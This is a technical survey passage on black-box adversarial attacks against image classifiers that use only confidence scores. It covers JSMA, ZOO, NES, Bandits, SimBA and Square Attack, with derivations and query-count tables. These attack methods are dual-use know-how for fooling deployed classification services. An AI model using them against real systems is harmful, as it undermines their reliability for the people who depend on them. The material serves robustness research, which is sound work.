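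For a small network, computation is not a major obstacle. Bhagoji and colleagues report that one of their attacks took 62,720 queries and 3.5 seconds on a digit classifier that they ran themselves. Sending that many queries to someone else's service could be expensive or could exceed the service's limit.

On large pictures, even computing time becomes a problem. Chen and colleagues say one run of Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 10 milliseconds each, 536,406 runs take an hour and a half and supply the derivatives for only one round. Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack changed an average of 410 pixels on this network. Changing 410 values two at a time would take 205 rounds and about 55 million one-sided queries. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries for targeted attacks on the same network, although they limited the size of the changes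 instead of the number of pixels.

### With probabilities, the target's score is enough

JSMA-F, the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, needs less information than its formula suggests. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) explains the saliency map as selecting pixels that raise the target's probability and lower the probabilities of the other classes. But probabilities add up to 1, so any pixel that raises the target's probability lowers the total for the others by the same amount. Each pixel's saliency score is therefore the square of the derivative of the target's probability, or zero if that derivative is negative. This result follows mathematically from the definition of softmax.

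The attacker therefore needs to see only the target's score. In each round, they brighten each available pixel slightly, record the target's score, and restore the pixel. They then pick the two pixels that raised the score most and turn them fully white.

Suppose the target class is fox, with a score of 0.0420, and brightening each of four pixels separately by 0.01 gives scores of 0.0428, 0.0423, 0.0415 and 0.0431. The estimated derivatives are 0.08, 0.03, −0.05 and 0.11, so the attacker whitens the first and fourth pixels. JSMA-F would choose the same pair if the exact derivatives had these values.

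Taking the logarithm of the target's score does not change this choice, because it divides every pixel's derivative by the same number, $F_t$. The attacker can use either the score or its logarithm, whichever is easier to measure.

JSMA-F is a real form of the attack, and on ordinary digit classifiers it needed fewer changes than the logit version. An attacker who can see the target's score precisely enough can run it without the weights.

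### With logits, no number of queries is enough

The logit version, JSMA-Z, is different, because networks with identical scores can have different logits. This is again a derivation. Take a network with logits $Z_k(x)$, choose any function $g(x)$ of the image, and build a second network with logits

$$Z'_k(x)=Z_k(x)+g(x)$$

Softmax turns the addition into a factor of $e^{g(x)}$ above and below the fraction line, and the two factors cancel. The second network therefore returns exactly the same scores as the first on every possible image. Its logits nevertheless have different derivatives:

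$$\frac{\partial Z'_k}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose there are three classes and $g(x)$ is the value of pixel $i$, so every logit's derivative with respect to that pixel rises by 1.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the target's logit | 1 | 2 |
| Sum for the other two logits | −1 | 1 |
| JSMA-Z's decision | Accepts the pixel | Rejects the pixel |

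The sum rises by 2 because it covers two classes. JSMA-Z accepts the pixel on one network and rejects it on the other, although both networks return the same scores for every input. An attacker therefore cannot determine JSMA-Z's saliency map from the scores, even with unlimited queries and scores given to full precision.

Such a network is easy to build by connecting pixel $i$ directly to every logit with a weight of 1. Training does not rule it out either, because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities and so is the same for both networks. Which one training produces depends on factors such as the starting weights and any penalty on large weights.

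The attacker can still learn something about the logits. Adding $g$ changes every logit's derivative by the same amount, so it leaves the differences between them unchanged. For $N$ classes, the attacker can measure

$$\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the target's derivative minus the average for the other classes. It is 1.5 for both networks in the table. If it is zero or negative, JSMA-Z cannot select the pixel, because that would require the target's logit to rise and the sum of the others to fall. If it is positive, one choice of $g$ makes JSMA-Z accept the pixel and another makes it reject the pixel. From the scores, an attacker can therefore identify some pixels that JSMA-Z would reject, but none that it would certainly accept.

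### Why taking logarithms doesn't recover JSMA-Z

Logarithms of the scores give the logits only up to a shared constant. The attack by Bhagoji and colleagues uses the difference between two logits, so the constant cancels. It doesn't cancel in JSMA-Z. The logarithm of a score is

$$\log F_k=Z_k-\log\sum_j e^{Z_j}$$

The second term is the same for every class in a given image, but it changes when a pixel changes, so its derivative alters both of the numbers that JSMA-Z uses.

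An attacker can still put log scores into JSMA-Z's formula. This amounts to attacking a network whose logits are the log scores, one of the many networks that would return those scores. The attack can then choose different pixels than JSMA-Z would on the real network. In the earlier example with "dog" as the target, JSMA-Z accepted pixel B even though the pixel lowered the dog's log score at a rate of 0.63. The version with log scores rejects it for that reason. Combey and colleagues note that JSMA's conditions on logits don't guarantee that the target's probability will rise, whereas the condition on its log score does, at least for small changes.

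Their weighted variant of JSMA has the same problem as JSMA-Z. It starts from the derivative of $\log F_t$, which an attacker can measure, but splits it into two parts and multiplies them. Adding $g$ to the logits changes each part, so the scores don't determine the product. Ranking pixels by the unsplit derivative gives the same order as JSMA-F.

None of this protects the classifier. Two networks that return the same scores on every image make the same mistakes, so they have exactly the same adversarial examples, although JSMA-Z may choose different pixels to change on each network. A score-based attacker cannot reproduce those choices, but may still find an equally good adversarial image another way.

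The impossibility also disappears if the classifier returns its logits. *Foolbox* (2017), a software package for testing classifiers, defines score-based attacks as those that don't need the model's gradients but can approximate them from probabilities or logits. With precise logits, $M+1$ queries are enough to estimate everything that JSMA-Z needs for one round.

### How rounding and saturation turn derivatives into zeros

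Finite differences work only if the returned scores show the change. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* describes two errors that depend on the step size. A large step makes the estimate less accurate because the derivative changes over the step. A small step makes the two scores nearly equal, so rounding can hide their difference.

If a classifier rounds its scores to $d$ decimal places, a one-sided estimate with step $h$ can only be a multiple of $10^{-d}/h$. With two decimals and a step of 0.01, every estimated derivative is a whole number, such as 0, 1 or −1. The table shows the estimated derivative of the dog score for the two cat photographs, using the same pixel as before and a step of 0.01.

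| Decimals returned | Less sure photograph | Surer photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | 0.198 | 0.00009 |
| Six | 0.199 | 0.0001 |
| Four | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 0 |

With two decimals, the dog score in the photograph the classifier is less sure about appears to jump from 0.11 to 0.12, and the estimate is five times too large. In the photograph it is surer about, the change disappears at four decimals. It is visible at six, but a pixel with half the effect would also produce an estimate of 0.0001. The attacker could not tell which pixel is better, and JSMA depends on that comparison.

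The photograph classified with more confidence is closer to the conditions JSMA was built for. Papernot and colleagues show three digits for which their network gave the correct class a score of about 0.99, and they rounded values below one in a million to zero. If a target class has a score of one in a million and a pixel raises the logarithm of that score at a rate of 2, increasing the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by only about 0.00000002. A service would have to return at least eight decimals to reveal this change, and more to rank the pixels.

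Carlini and Wagner found that, for one attack objective based on probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. Finite differences are therefore least reliable at the start of the attack, when the attacker has to choose the first pixels.

A larger step can help. Suppose the attacker raises the pixel by 1 in the photograph the classifier is surer about, and the logits keep changing at the same rates. The dog score then rises from 0.000045 to 0.000335, or from 0 to 0.0003 when rounded to four decimals. The rounded scores give an estimate of the derivative that is about three times the true value, but no longer zero. With unrounded scores, the attacker could take logarithms and recover the correct rate of 2, but this is impossible when a score is rounded to zero, because zero has no logarithm.

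A large step also suits JSMA, which turns pixels fully white, because the attacker measures the effect of that actual change instead of predicting it from a small one. This makes the method more a search over pixels than an estimate of derivatives.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested rounding and step size on images of digits. With unrounded scores and an objective based on the difference between log scores, steps from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked about equally well. When they measured changes in the raw probability instead, a step of 1 worked best. Without rounding, the single-step log-score attack succeeded on 92.9% of images on one network and 98.9% on another. When they rounded the scores to two decimals, the log-score attack found no adversarial examples with a step of 0.01. With a step of 1, it succeeded on 7% of images, and the raw-probability attack succeeded on 11%.

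Scores can also become zero without deliberate rounding. A 32-bit number cannot represent positive values much below $10^{-45}$, so if a class's logit is more than about 100 below the highest logit, its score becomes exactly zero. Defensive distillation often produces gaps of this size. Small changes to the image then leave the score at zero, so the estimated derivative is zero too.

This is why JSMA-F almost always failed on distilled digit classifiers. Wiyatno and Xu found much the same on other images. When JSMA-F brightened pixels, it succeeded on 2.6% of small pictures of clothing and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The successful attacks changed an average of only three to four input values, so those images were probably already close to another class. JSMA-Z succeeded on every image in both collections. Both versions had white-box access, but an attacker who sees only 32-bit scores cannot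 switch to logits when the probabilities stop changing.

### What "need" means here

JSMA as Papernot and colleagues wrote it needs white-box access, because the algorithm takes the network as an input and computes the derivatives from its weights. Measuring the derivatives with queries instead requires modifying the algorithm. An attacker can run the original algorithm on their own copy of the classifier, but this gives the copy's derivatives rather than the target's.

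In principle, JSMA-F does not need the weights, because an attacker can estimate the saliency map as closely as they like from precise values of the target class's score. JSMA-Z needs the logits, which an attacker can compute from the weights or read from a classifier that returns them, but cannot recover from probabilities.

The number of queries depends mainly on the size of the image. A handwritten digit takes about 12,600, which is a lot but possible if the service allows that many and returns confidence scores with enough decimal places. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, a single round takes at least 268,204 queries, so measuring every derivative separately is impractical. An attacker without the weights needs a way to learn about many pixels from each query.

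## Estimating the gradient from confidence scores

JSMA compares individual pixels, so it needs an accurate derivative for each one. Most other white-box attacks need only a direction in which to move the whole image. They reduce the classifier's output to one number, such as the margin, and follow its gradient, which is the list of that number's derivatives with respect to each input value. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can in principle run any of these attacks with an estimated gradient instead of the exact one.

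Working with a single number, the margin, saves queries because the attack can tolerate more error in the gradient estimate. If the estimate has the wrong sign at some pixels, an attack that moves every pixel still lowers the margin as long as the pixels with the right sign have a larger combined effect on it. Combining the scores into one number doesn't save queries directly, because each query returns all the scores anyway.

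The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel once by a fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the margin. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and limits how far each pixel can end up from its original value. With a limit of 0.05, a pixel that starts at 0.40 must stay between 0.35 and 0.45, so if a step takes it to 0.46, the attack resets it to 0.45.

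### ZOO: a few input values at a time

ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, is Chen and colleagues' black-box version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. For an original image $x_0$ and target class $t$, it searches for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\|x-x_0\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t}\log F_i(x)-\log F_t(x),\;0\Big\}$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second is the gap between the log scores of the highest-scoring non-target class and the target, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses logits where ZOO uses log scores, but the gaps between classes are the same. With exact scores, the two attacks minimise the same quantity and differ only in how they get its gradient.

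In each round, ZOO picks 128 input values at random. It raises and lowers each one separately by 0.0001, which takes 256 queries, and computes 128 two-sided differences. It then updates only those 128 values. This method, called coordinate descent, lets the attack make its first change to an Inception-v3 picture after 256 queries instead of the 536,406 that a full two-sided gradient would take. The size of each update comes from Adam, a standard rule that keeps running averages of each value's past derivatives. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which uses the curvature too, but Adam was usually faster and changed the images less.

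A step of 0.0001 is far smaller than 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, so ZOO as tested works only on a classifier that accepts unrounded pixel values.

For large images, the attack searches a smaller space by optimising a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. It then enlarges the pattern and adds it to the image, so each value controls a patch about nine pixels wide. A coarse pattern may be unable to fool the classifier, so for difficult images the attack refines it to 64 by 64 and later to 128 by 128. With the finer patterns, it also uses importance sampling, choosing values more often from the regions it has changed most so far. Those regions tend to lie near the main object.

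Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the white-box original. Distances are average Euclidean distances.

| Images and goal | White-box success | ZOO success | White-box distance | ZOO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Digits, targeted | 100% | 98.9% | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 96.8% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
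| Inception-v3, untargeted | 100% | 88.9% | 0.37 | 1.20 |

On small images, attacks using estimated derivatives are almost as good as white-box attacks, but they take longer. A targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph took 3.95 minutes, compared with 0.16 minutes for the white-box attack.

Chen and colleagues stopped each attack on Inception-v3 after 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, and used only the coarsest pattern, which has 3,072 values. The attack estimated 192,000 derivatives, which they note is fewer than the picture's 268,203 input values. That is about 62 estimates for each value in the pattern.

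The one targeted attack tried on this network used a picture of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. The network originally gave "bagel" 97% and the target, "grand piano", 0.0006%. ZOO first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, when "grand piano" led all 1,000 classes with a score of just over 0.6%. The attack took 17,403 rounds without importance sampling, and it had still failed after 20,000 when the pattern wasn't gradually refined. These figures come from a single picture, so they show that such an attack is possible but not how often it works.

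### Measuring pixels in groups

ZOO still spends two queries on every derivative. Bhagoji and colleagues instead divide the input values at random into groups of $k$ and change a whole group at once. If $L$ is the number the attacker wants to lower and $v$ is a pattern with 1 for every value in the group and 0 elsewhere, they compute

$$\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta k}$$

This is the average derivative within the group, and the attack uses it for every member. With groups of eight, a digit has 98 groups, so each gradient estimate takes 196 queries instead of 1,568.

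Suppose two pixels with derivatives of 0.3 and −0.1 form a group. Their average is 0.1, so the attack darkens both to lower $L$. Darkening each by 0.01 changes $L$ by −0.003 and +0.001, a net fall of 0.002. Brightening the second pixel instead would make the fall 0.004. For small changes, adjusting a group this way never raises $L$, but it lowers $L$ very little when the derivatives nearly cancel.

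Bhagoji and colleagues tested this with untargeted attacks that could change each value by at most 0.3 for digits and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Attack | Digits: queries | Digits: success | Photographs: queries | Photographs: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every value | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 196 | 61.5% | 768 | 66.8% |
| Many steps, every value | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 | 100% |
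| Many steps, groups of eight | 8,000 | 98.4% | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Grouping harms a single-step attack much more than a many-step one, probably because the attack draws new groups at each step, so a pixel that moves the wrong way in one step often moves the right way in the next. Such errors matter more in targeted attacks. On the same digit classifier, grouping reduced the success of a many-step targeted attack from 99.7% to 73.8%, although on photographs success fell only from 100% to 97.0%.

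An attacker with images similar to the training data can replace the random groups with principal components, the patterns in which those images vary most. In the one-step attack on digits, Bhagoji and colleagues achieved a success rate of 88.1% with 100 components and about 200 queries. In many-step targeted attacks, components had a higher success rate than groups on digits (96.2% versus 73.8%) but a lower one on photographs (81.0% versus 97.0%).

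### Estimates from random directions

The groups in this method don't overlap, so each query changes only a few pixels. Ilyas and colleagues change every pixel in every query. They draw a random pattern $u$, with each entry taken from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and query the image once with a little of the pattern added and once with the same amount subtracted. From $n$ such pairs they estimate the gradient as

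$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\;u_i$$

The fraction measures how fast $L$ changes as the image moves in the direction $u_i$. Multiplying it by $u_i$ gives a value for each pixel. Each value combines that pixel's effect on $L$ with the effects of the other pixels. Because the entries of $u_i$ are independent, the other pixels' effects average out over many pairs, leaving each pixel's own derivative.

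The method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), which optimise the average value of a function over random variations of its input. The pairing, known as antithetic sampling, matters because $L(x)$ is large compared with the changes being measured. If $L$ is 0.7 and $\sigma$ is 0.001, multiplying a single unpaired value by $u_i/\sigma$ would add about 700 times a random pattern to the estimate. Subtracting the second query removes this term. An attacker can instead subtract the score of the unchanged image, as in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019). That takes $n+1$ queries instead of $2n$ but gives only one-sided differences.

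A two-pixel image shows how the estimates combine. Suppose the true gradient is (0.3, −0.1) and the attacker draws the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Direction | Rate of change of $L$ | Estimate of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) |
| (1, −1) | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Average | | (0.3, −0.1) |

The average is exact because the directions are perpendicular and there are as many of them as pixels. An attacker who used only the first direction would get the wrong sign for the second pixel. Moving both pixels against that estimate would still lower $L$, since the first pixel has the larger effect.

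Ilyas and colleagues use the estimate in projected gradient descent. Each step uses 50 queries, in 25 pairs, and moves every pixel by 0.01 according to the sign of its estimated derivative, keeping the total change to each pixel within 0.05. The attack succeeded against Inception-v3 on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures with randomly chosen target classes. It took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

### How accuracy depends on the number of pixels

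Attackers usually fix the length of each step, so only the direction of the gradient estimate matters. The standard measure of how accurate the direction is is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Take $n$ perpendicular directions of length 1 in a space of $d$ input values. The estimate $\hat g=\sum_i (g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$ is then the part of the true gradient $g$ that lies within those directions. Its squared cosine with $g$ is

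$$\cos^2\theta=\frac{\|\hat g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(g\cdot u_i)^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

Each term is the squared cosine between $g$ and one direction. For a complete set of $d$ perpendicular directions, the terms add up to 1 by Pythagoras's theorem. If the directions are random, every term has the same average, $1/d$, so the sum of $n$ terms averages $n/d$. The cosine is therefore about $\sqrt{n/d}$. In the two-pixel example, the squared cosines are 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 1 and average $1/2$.

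For 25 directions and the 268,203 input values of Inception-v3, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. The cosine grows with the square root of the number of directions, so reaching 0.1 takes about 2,700 directions and reaching 0.5 takes about 67,000. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove the same $n/d$ relation.

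The random directions in NES are only nearly perpendicular. For independent random directions of equal length, a formula by Cheng, Dong and colleagues implies $n/(d+n-1)$ instead of $n/d$. The difference is negligible for 25 directions, but with as many directions as pixels, independent directions capture only about half as much as perpendicular ones would.

### Why such a poor estimate is enough

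A step along an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.01 lowers $L$ by about 1% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. The attack still works, partly because the small gains accumulate. Every estimate contains a little of the true gradient, while the rest is random and differs each time. If the gradient stayed the same for all 231 steps of a typical NES attack, the 5,775 directions together would give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.15.

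The limit on the changes is also loose. Moving all 268,203 values by 0.05 amounts to a Euclidean distance of 26, whereas the white-box attack in Chen and colleagues' test needed an average of only 0.37 for an untargeted misclassification. A targeted attack requires a larger change, but it can still succeed even if most of the movement is in directions that hardly affect the score.

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested how accurate the signs must be. Its one-step attack used the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the input values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% were correct. With a limit of 0.05, this fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 pictures. An attack can therefore tolerate many wrong signs, but these signs were much more accurate than those from one NES step. They had a cosine of about 0.2 with the ideal pattern of signs, and NES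 would need about 10,700 random directions to match that in one step. NES with 25 directions therefore relies on repeated steps as well as on the attack's tolerance for wrong signs.

Using more directions per step doesn't necessarily help. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that for smooth, bowl-shaped functions and a well-chosen step length, the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to the squared cosine. Doubling the number of directions then doubles both the guaranteed progress and the queries per step, so the bound on total queries stays the same. That bound is also proportional to $d$, so random directions have no advantage over single pixels in this analysis. However, a classifier's margin isn't bowl-shaped, and an attacker only has to cross the border to another class, not find the lowest point. The typical NES attack finished with about 2% of the queries needed for a single full two-sided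 gradient.

### Bandits: using what the attacker already knows

An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand can do little better than NES. For any set of measured directions, the best estimate is the part of the gradient that lies in the space they span. NES comes close to this because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry also prove a bound on the gap between the two estimates, but it is too loose to show that they are close. For 100 queries on an image with 300,000 values, the bound is larger than the largest possible gap.

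Gradients do have predictable features, though. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured the true gradients along the path of NES attacks and found that those at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES discards each estimate after one step, so it doesn't use this similarity. They also found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, just as they tend to have similar colours.

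Their attack, Bandits, uses both features. Its name comes from bandit optimisation, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the result of that choice. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. In each round, they draw a random direction $u$, shift the guess slightly towards $u$ and slightly away from it, and use one query to test each version. When the changes have a limit on their Euclidean length, the update is, apart from constants,

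$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,\frac{L\big(x+h(v+\delta u)\big)-L\big(x+h(v-\delta u)\big)}{2h\delta}\,u$$

Here $h$ and $\delta$ set the size of the test, and $\eta$ sets how fast the guess changes. The attacker then uses the new guess to move the image slightly and starts the next round from there.

For small tests, $v$ cancels in the subtraction, and the fraction is the rate of change of $L$ along $u$. Each round therefore adds one NES-style estimate to a running total. In the two-pixel example with $\eta=1$, the guess starts at (0, 0) and becomes (0.2, 0.2) after the first direction and (0.6, −0.2) after the second. This final guess is twice the true gradient, so it points in the right direction.

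Old estimates become less useful as the image changes. A formula by Cheng, Wu and Zhu gives a rough estimate of the benefit of reusing them, though it was made for a related method that also measures the slope along the previous estimate. If successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would level off at about 0.022 with 25 new directions per step, compared with 0.01 without reuse. NES would need about 130 directions per step to reach 0.022.

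Bandits exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels by keeping one value per colour for each block of 6 by 6 pixels. This reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of 36, to about 7,450, and makes the cosine between the estimate and a blurred version of the gradient about six times larger. The attack loses the detail that blurring removes. Blocks of neighbours should work better than Bhagoji and colleagues' random groups of the same size, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, which don't cancel when averaged.

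Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry ran untargeted attacks against Inception-v3 on 10,000 images and allowed up to 10,000 queries for each. They report results for a limit on the largest change ($L_\infty$) and for a limit on the Euclidean distance ($L_2$), but do not state the limits. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | $L_\infty$: queries | $L_\infty$: failures | $L_2$: queries | $L_2$: failures |
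|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandits, previous steps only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandits, previous steps and blocks | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

Under the $L_\infty$ limit, reusing previous steps appears to raise the number of queries slightly, because the attack also succeeds on harder pictures, which take longer. On the pictures that NES could solve, the attack needed 1,214 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES and 703 for the full version. Under the $L_2$ limit, the full version needed 999 queries and NES needed 2,938, which is 2.9 times as many, although the paper's text gives the factor as 5.

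The advantage is less consistent on other networks. Under the $L_2$ limit, Bandits failed on 17.2% of pictures with the VGG16 network, and NES on 11.6%. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had tuned both attacks only for Inception-v3, which may explain part of this.

NES and Bandits are still in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds on both and on four other score-based attacks. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) applies the same cosine analysis to label-only attacks.

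### Which query counts are comparable

The table lists the main results for each method. Chen and colleagues report rounds instead of queries, so the ZOO query counts are 256 times the maximum number of rounds.

| Attack | Classifier | Goal | Limit on changes | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Digits | Targeted | None; minimises $L_2$ | 98.9% | Up to 768,000 per run |
| ZOO | CIFAR-10 | Targeted | None; minimises $L_2$ | 96.8% | Up to 256,000 per run |
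| ZOO | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | None; minimises $L_2$ | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| Groups of eight | Digits | Untargeted | $L_\infty$ of 0.3 | 98.4% | 8,000 |
| Groups of eight | CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | $L_\infty$ of 0.03 | 99.0% | 7,680 |
| NES | Inception-v3 | Targeted | $L_\infty$ of 0.05 | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| NES | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | $L_\infty$, value not stated | 77.8% | Mean 1,735 |
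| Bandits | Inception-v3 | Untargeted | $L_\infty$, value not stated | 95.4% | Mean 1,117 |

Only the last two rows come from the same test. In the two NES rows, the targeted attack could use up to a million queries per image, while the untargeted attack could use up to 10,000.

The ZOO counts are especially hard to compare with the rest because ZOO continues after its first success to make the change smaller, whereas the other attacks can stop as soon as they succeed within their limit. Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO, but acknowledge that the results can't be compared directly because the limits differ and ZOO runs for a fixed number of rounds.

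Bhagoji and colleagues say that ZOO uses 192 times as many queries as their grouped attack on digits. That ratio is based on about 1.5 million queries for ZOO, but their supplement gives 770,000, which would halve it. Neither count includes ZOO's search for the constant $c$, which can repeat the whole attack up to nine times. ZOO also produced smaller changes, with an average Euclidean distance of 1.5 compared with 1.9 for the grouped attack.

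They also compared grouping with random directions, using a method called SPSA that they consider equivalent to NES. With about the same number of queries, grouping succeeded on 98.4% of digits and 99.0% of photographs, compared with 96.7% and 88.0% for SPSA. But their SPSA attack took a step after every pair of queries, while Ilyas and colleagues averaged 25 pairs before each step. The comparison therefore doesn't show that grouping beats NES as Ilyas and colleagues ran it.

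## Searching with scores and no gradient, including few-pixel attacks

NES spends 50 queries on estimating a gradient before each move. An attacker can skip the estimate, make a trial change to the image and keep it if the margin falls. Writing $f$ for the margin and $u$ for the trial change, the rule is

$$x\leftarrow\begin{cases}x+u & \text{if } f(x+u)<f(x)\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the cat photograph that the classifier is less sure about, the attacker keeps the change that lowers the margin from 0.730 to 0.684, then tries another. Each trial takes one query because the attacker already knows the current image's margin. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* calls this method random search and treats it as the main alternative to gradient estimation.

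The attacker only needs to know which of two margins is lower, not by how much. The trial changes can also be large, and a change of 0.05 or 0.2 is more likely to alter a rounded score than ZOO's steps of 0.0001.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, apply the rule to a fixed list of perpendicular directions, each of length 1. Their attack, SimBA, picks a direction at random, without repeats, and adds a small multiple $\epsilon$ of it to the image. If the correct class's score falls, the attack keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the same amount from the image instead. If neither change lowers the score, it leaves the image as it was and picks another direction.

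If half of the first trials succeed and the rest need a second one, each direction takes 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 1.5 per update. Because the directions are perpendicular, the image's Euclidean distance from the original after $T$ kept changes is $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$, or slightly less if some pixels reach their limits. With a step of $\epsilon = 0.2$, 100 changes give a distance of 2 and 400 give a distance of 4.

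In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It starts with the coarsest eighth of these patterns and adds finer ones if those run out. In a test on ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a coarse pattern lowered the correct class's score for 98% of the patterns, compared with 73% for single colour values.

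Guo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Attack | Average queries | Average Euclidean distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

A few difficult pictures raise these averages. The median was 944 queries for SimBA and 582 for SimBA-DCT. The NES row is a poor comparison because NES limits the largest change to any pixel and changes every pixel by a similar amount, which produces a large Euclidean distance.

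In targeted attacks, SimBA succeeded on every picture with a median of 7,038 queries. SimBA-DCT had a lower median, 4,854, but succeeded on only 96.5% of pictures, probably because coarse patterns alone cannot fool the network on some of them. The coarse patterns did not help on small CIFAR-10 photographs, where targeted attacks took an average of 322 queries with single values and 353 with patterns.

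### Square Attack: random patches

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a whole patch of the image in each trial. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. If each value may change by at most 0.05, it randomly raises or lowers each of the three colours in each stripe by the full 0.05.

It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position. For each colour, it either adds 0.05 to the original value of every pixel in the square or subtracts 0.05 from every one, and it keeps the new square if the margin falls. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the squares' sides start at 50 pixels and shrink to 35 after 10 trials, 25 after 50 and eventually 3 after 8,000. Shrinking the squares lets the attack make big changes early and refine the result later.

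A limit on the Euclidean distance needs a different version of the attack, because changes to all the pixels count toward the same limit. In each trial, the attack picks two windows, removes the existing change from one, and uses the distance this frees to make a larger change in the other.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using up to 10,000 queries on each. The largest permitted change to a picture was 0.05 under the first limit and a Euclidean distance of 5 under the second. The averages count only successful attacks.

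| Limit and attack | Inception-v3: failures | Inception-v3: queries | ResNet-50: failures | ResNet-50: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$: Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 1.4% | 727 |
| $L_\infty$: SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 0.1% | 129 |
| $L_\infty$: Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 73 |
| $L_2$: Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 6.8% | 939 |
| $L_2$: SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 12.7% | 582 |
| $L_2$: Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 0.7% | 616 |

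SignHunter guesses the sign of every derivative, flips the signs in large blocks and then smaller ones, and keeps each flip that improves the attack. The SignHunter paper presents this as a way to estimate the gradient's signs, but the method uses the same rule as Square Attack for keeping changes.

Under the Euclidean limit, on the pictures that all three attacks succeeded on, Square Attack averaged 352 queries on Inception-v3 and 287 on ResNet-50, while SimBA-DCT averaged 647 and 563. SimBA-DCT appears to need the fewest queries overall only because it failed on many of the harder pictures.

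The two studies also disagree about SimBA-DCT and Bandits. On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that SimBA-DCT succeeded more often than Bandits, while Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it failed nearly twice as often. The second study set a fixed limit on distance and a smaller query budget, so an attack's rank can depend on the test conditions.

Against a third network, VGG-16, the median attack needed one query, so for at least half of the pictures the starting stripes fooled the network before any search began.

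### Why searching can take fewer queries

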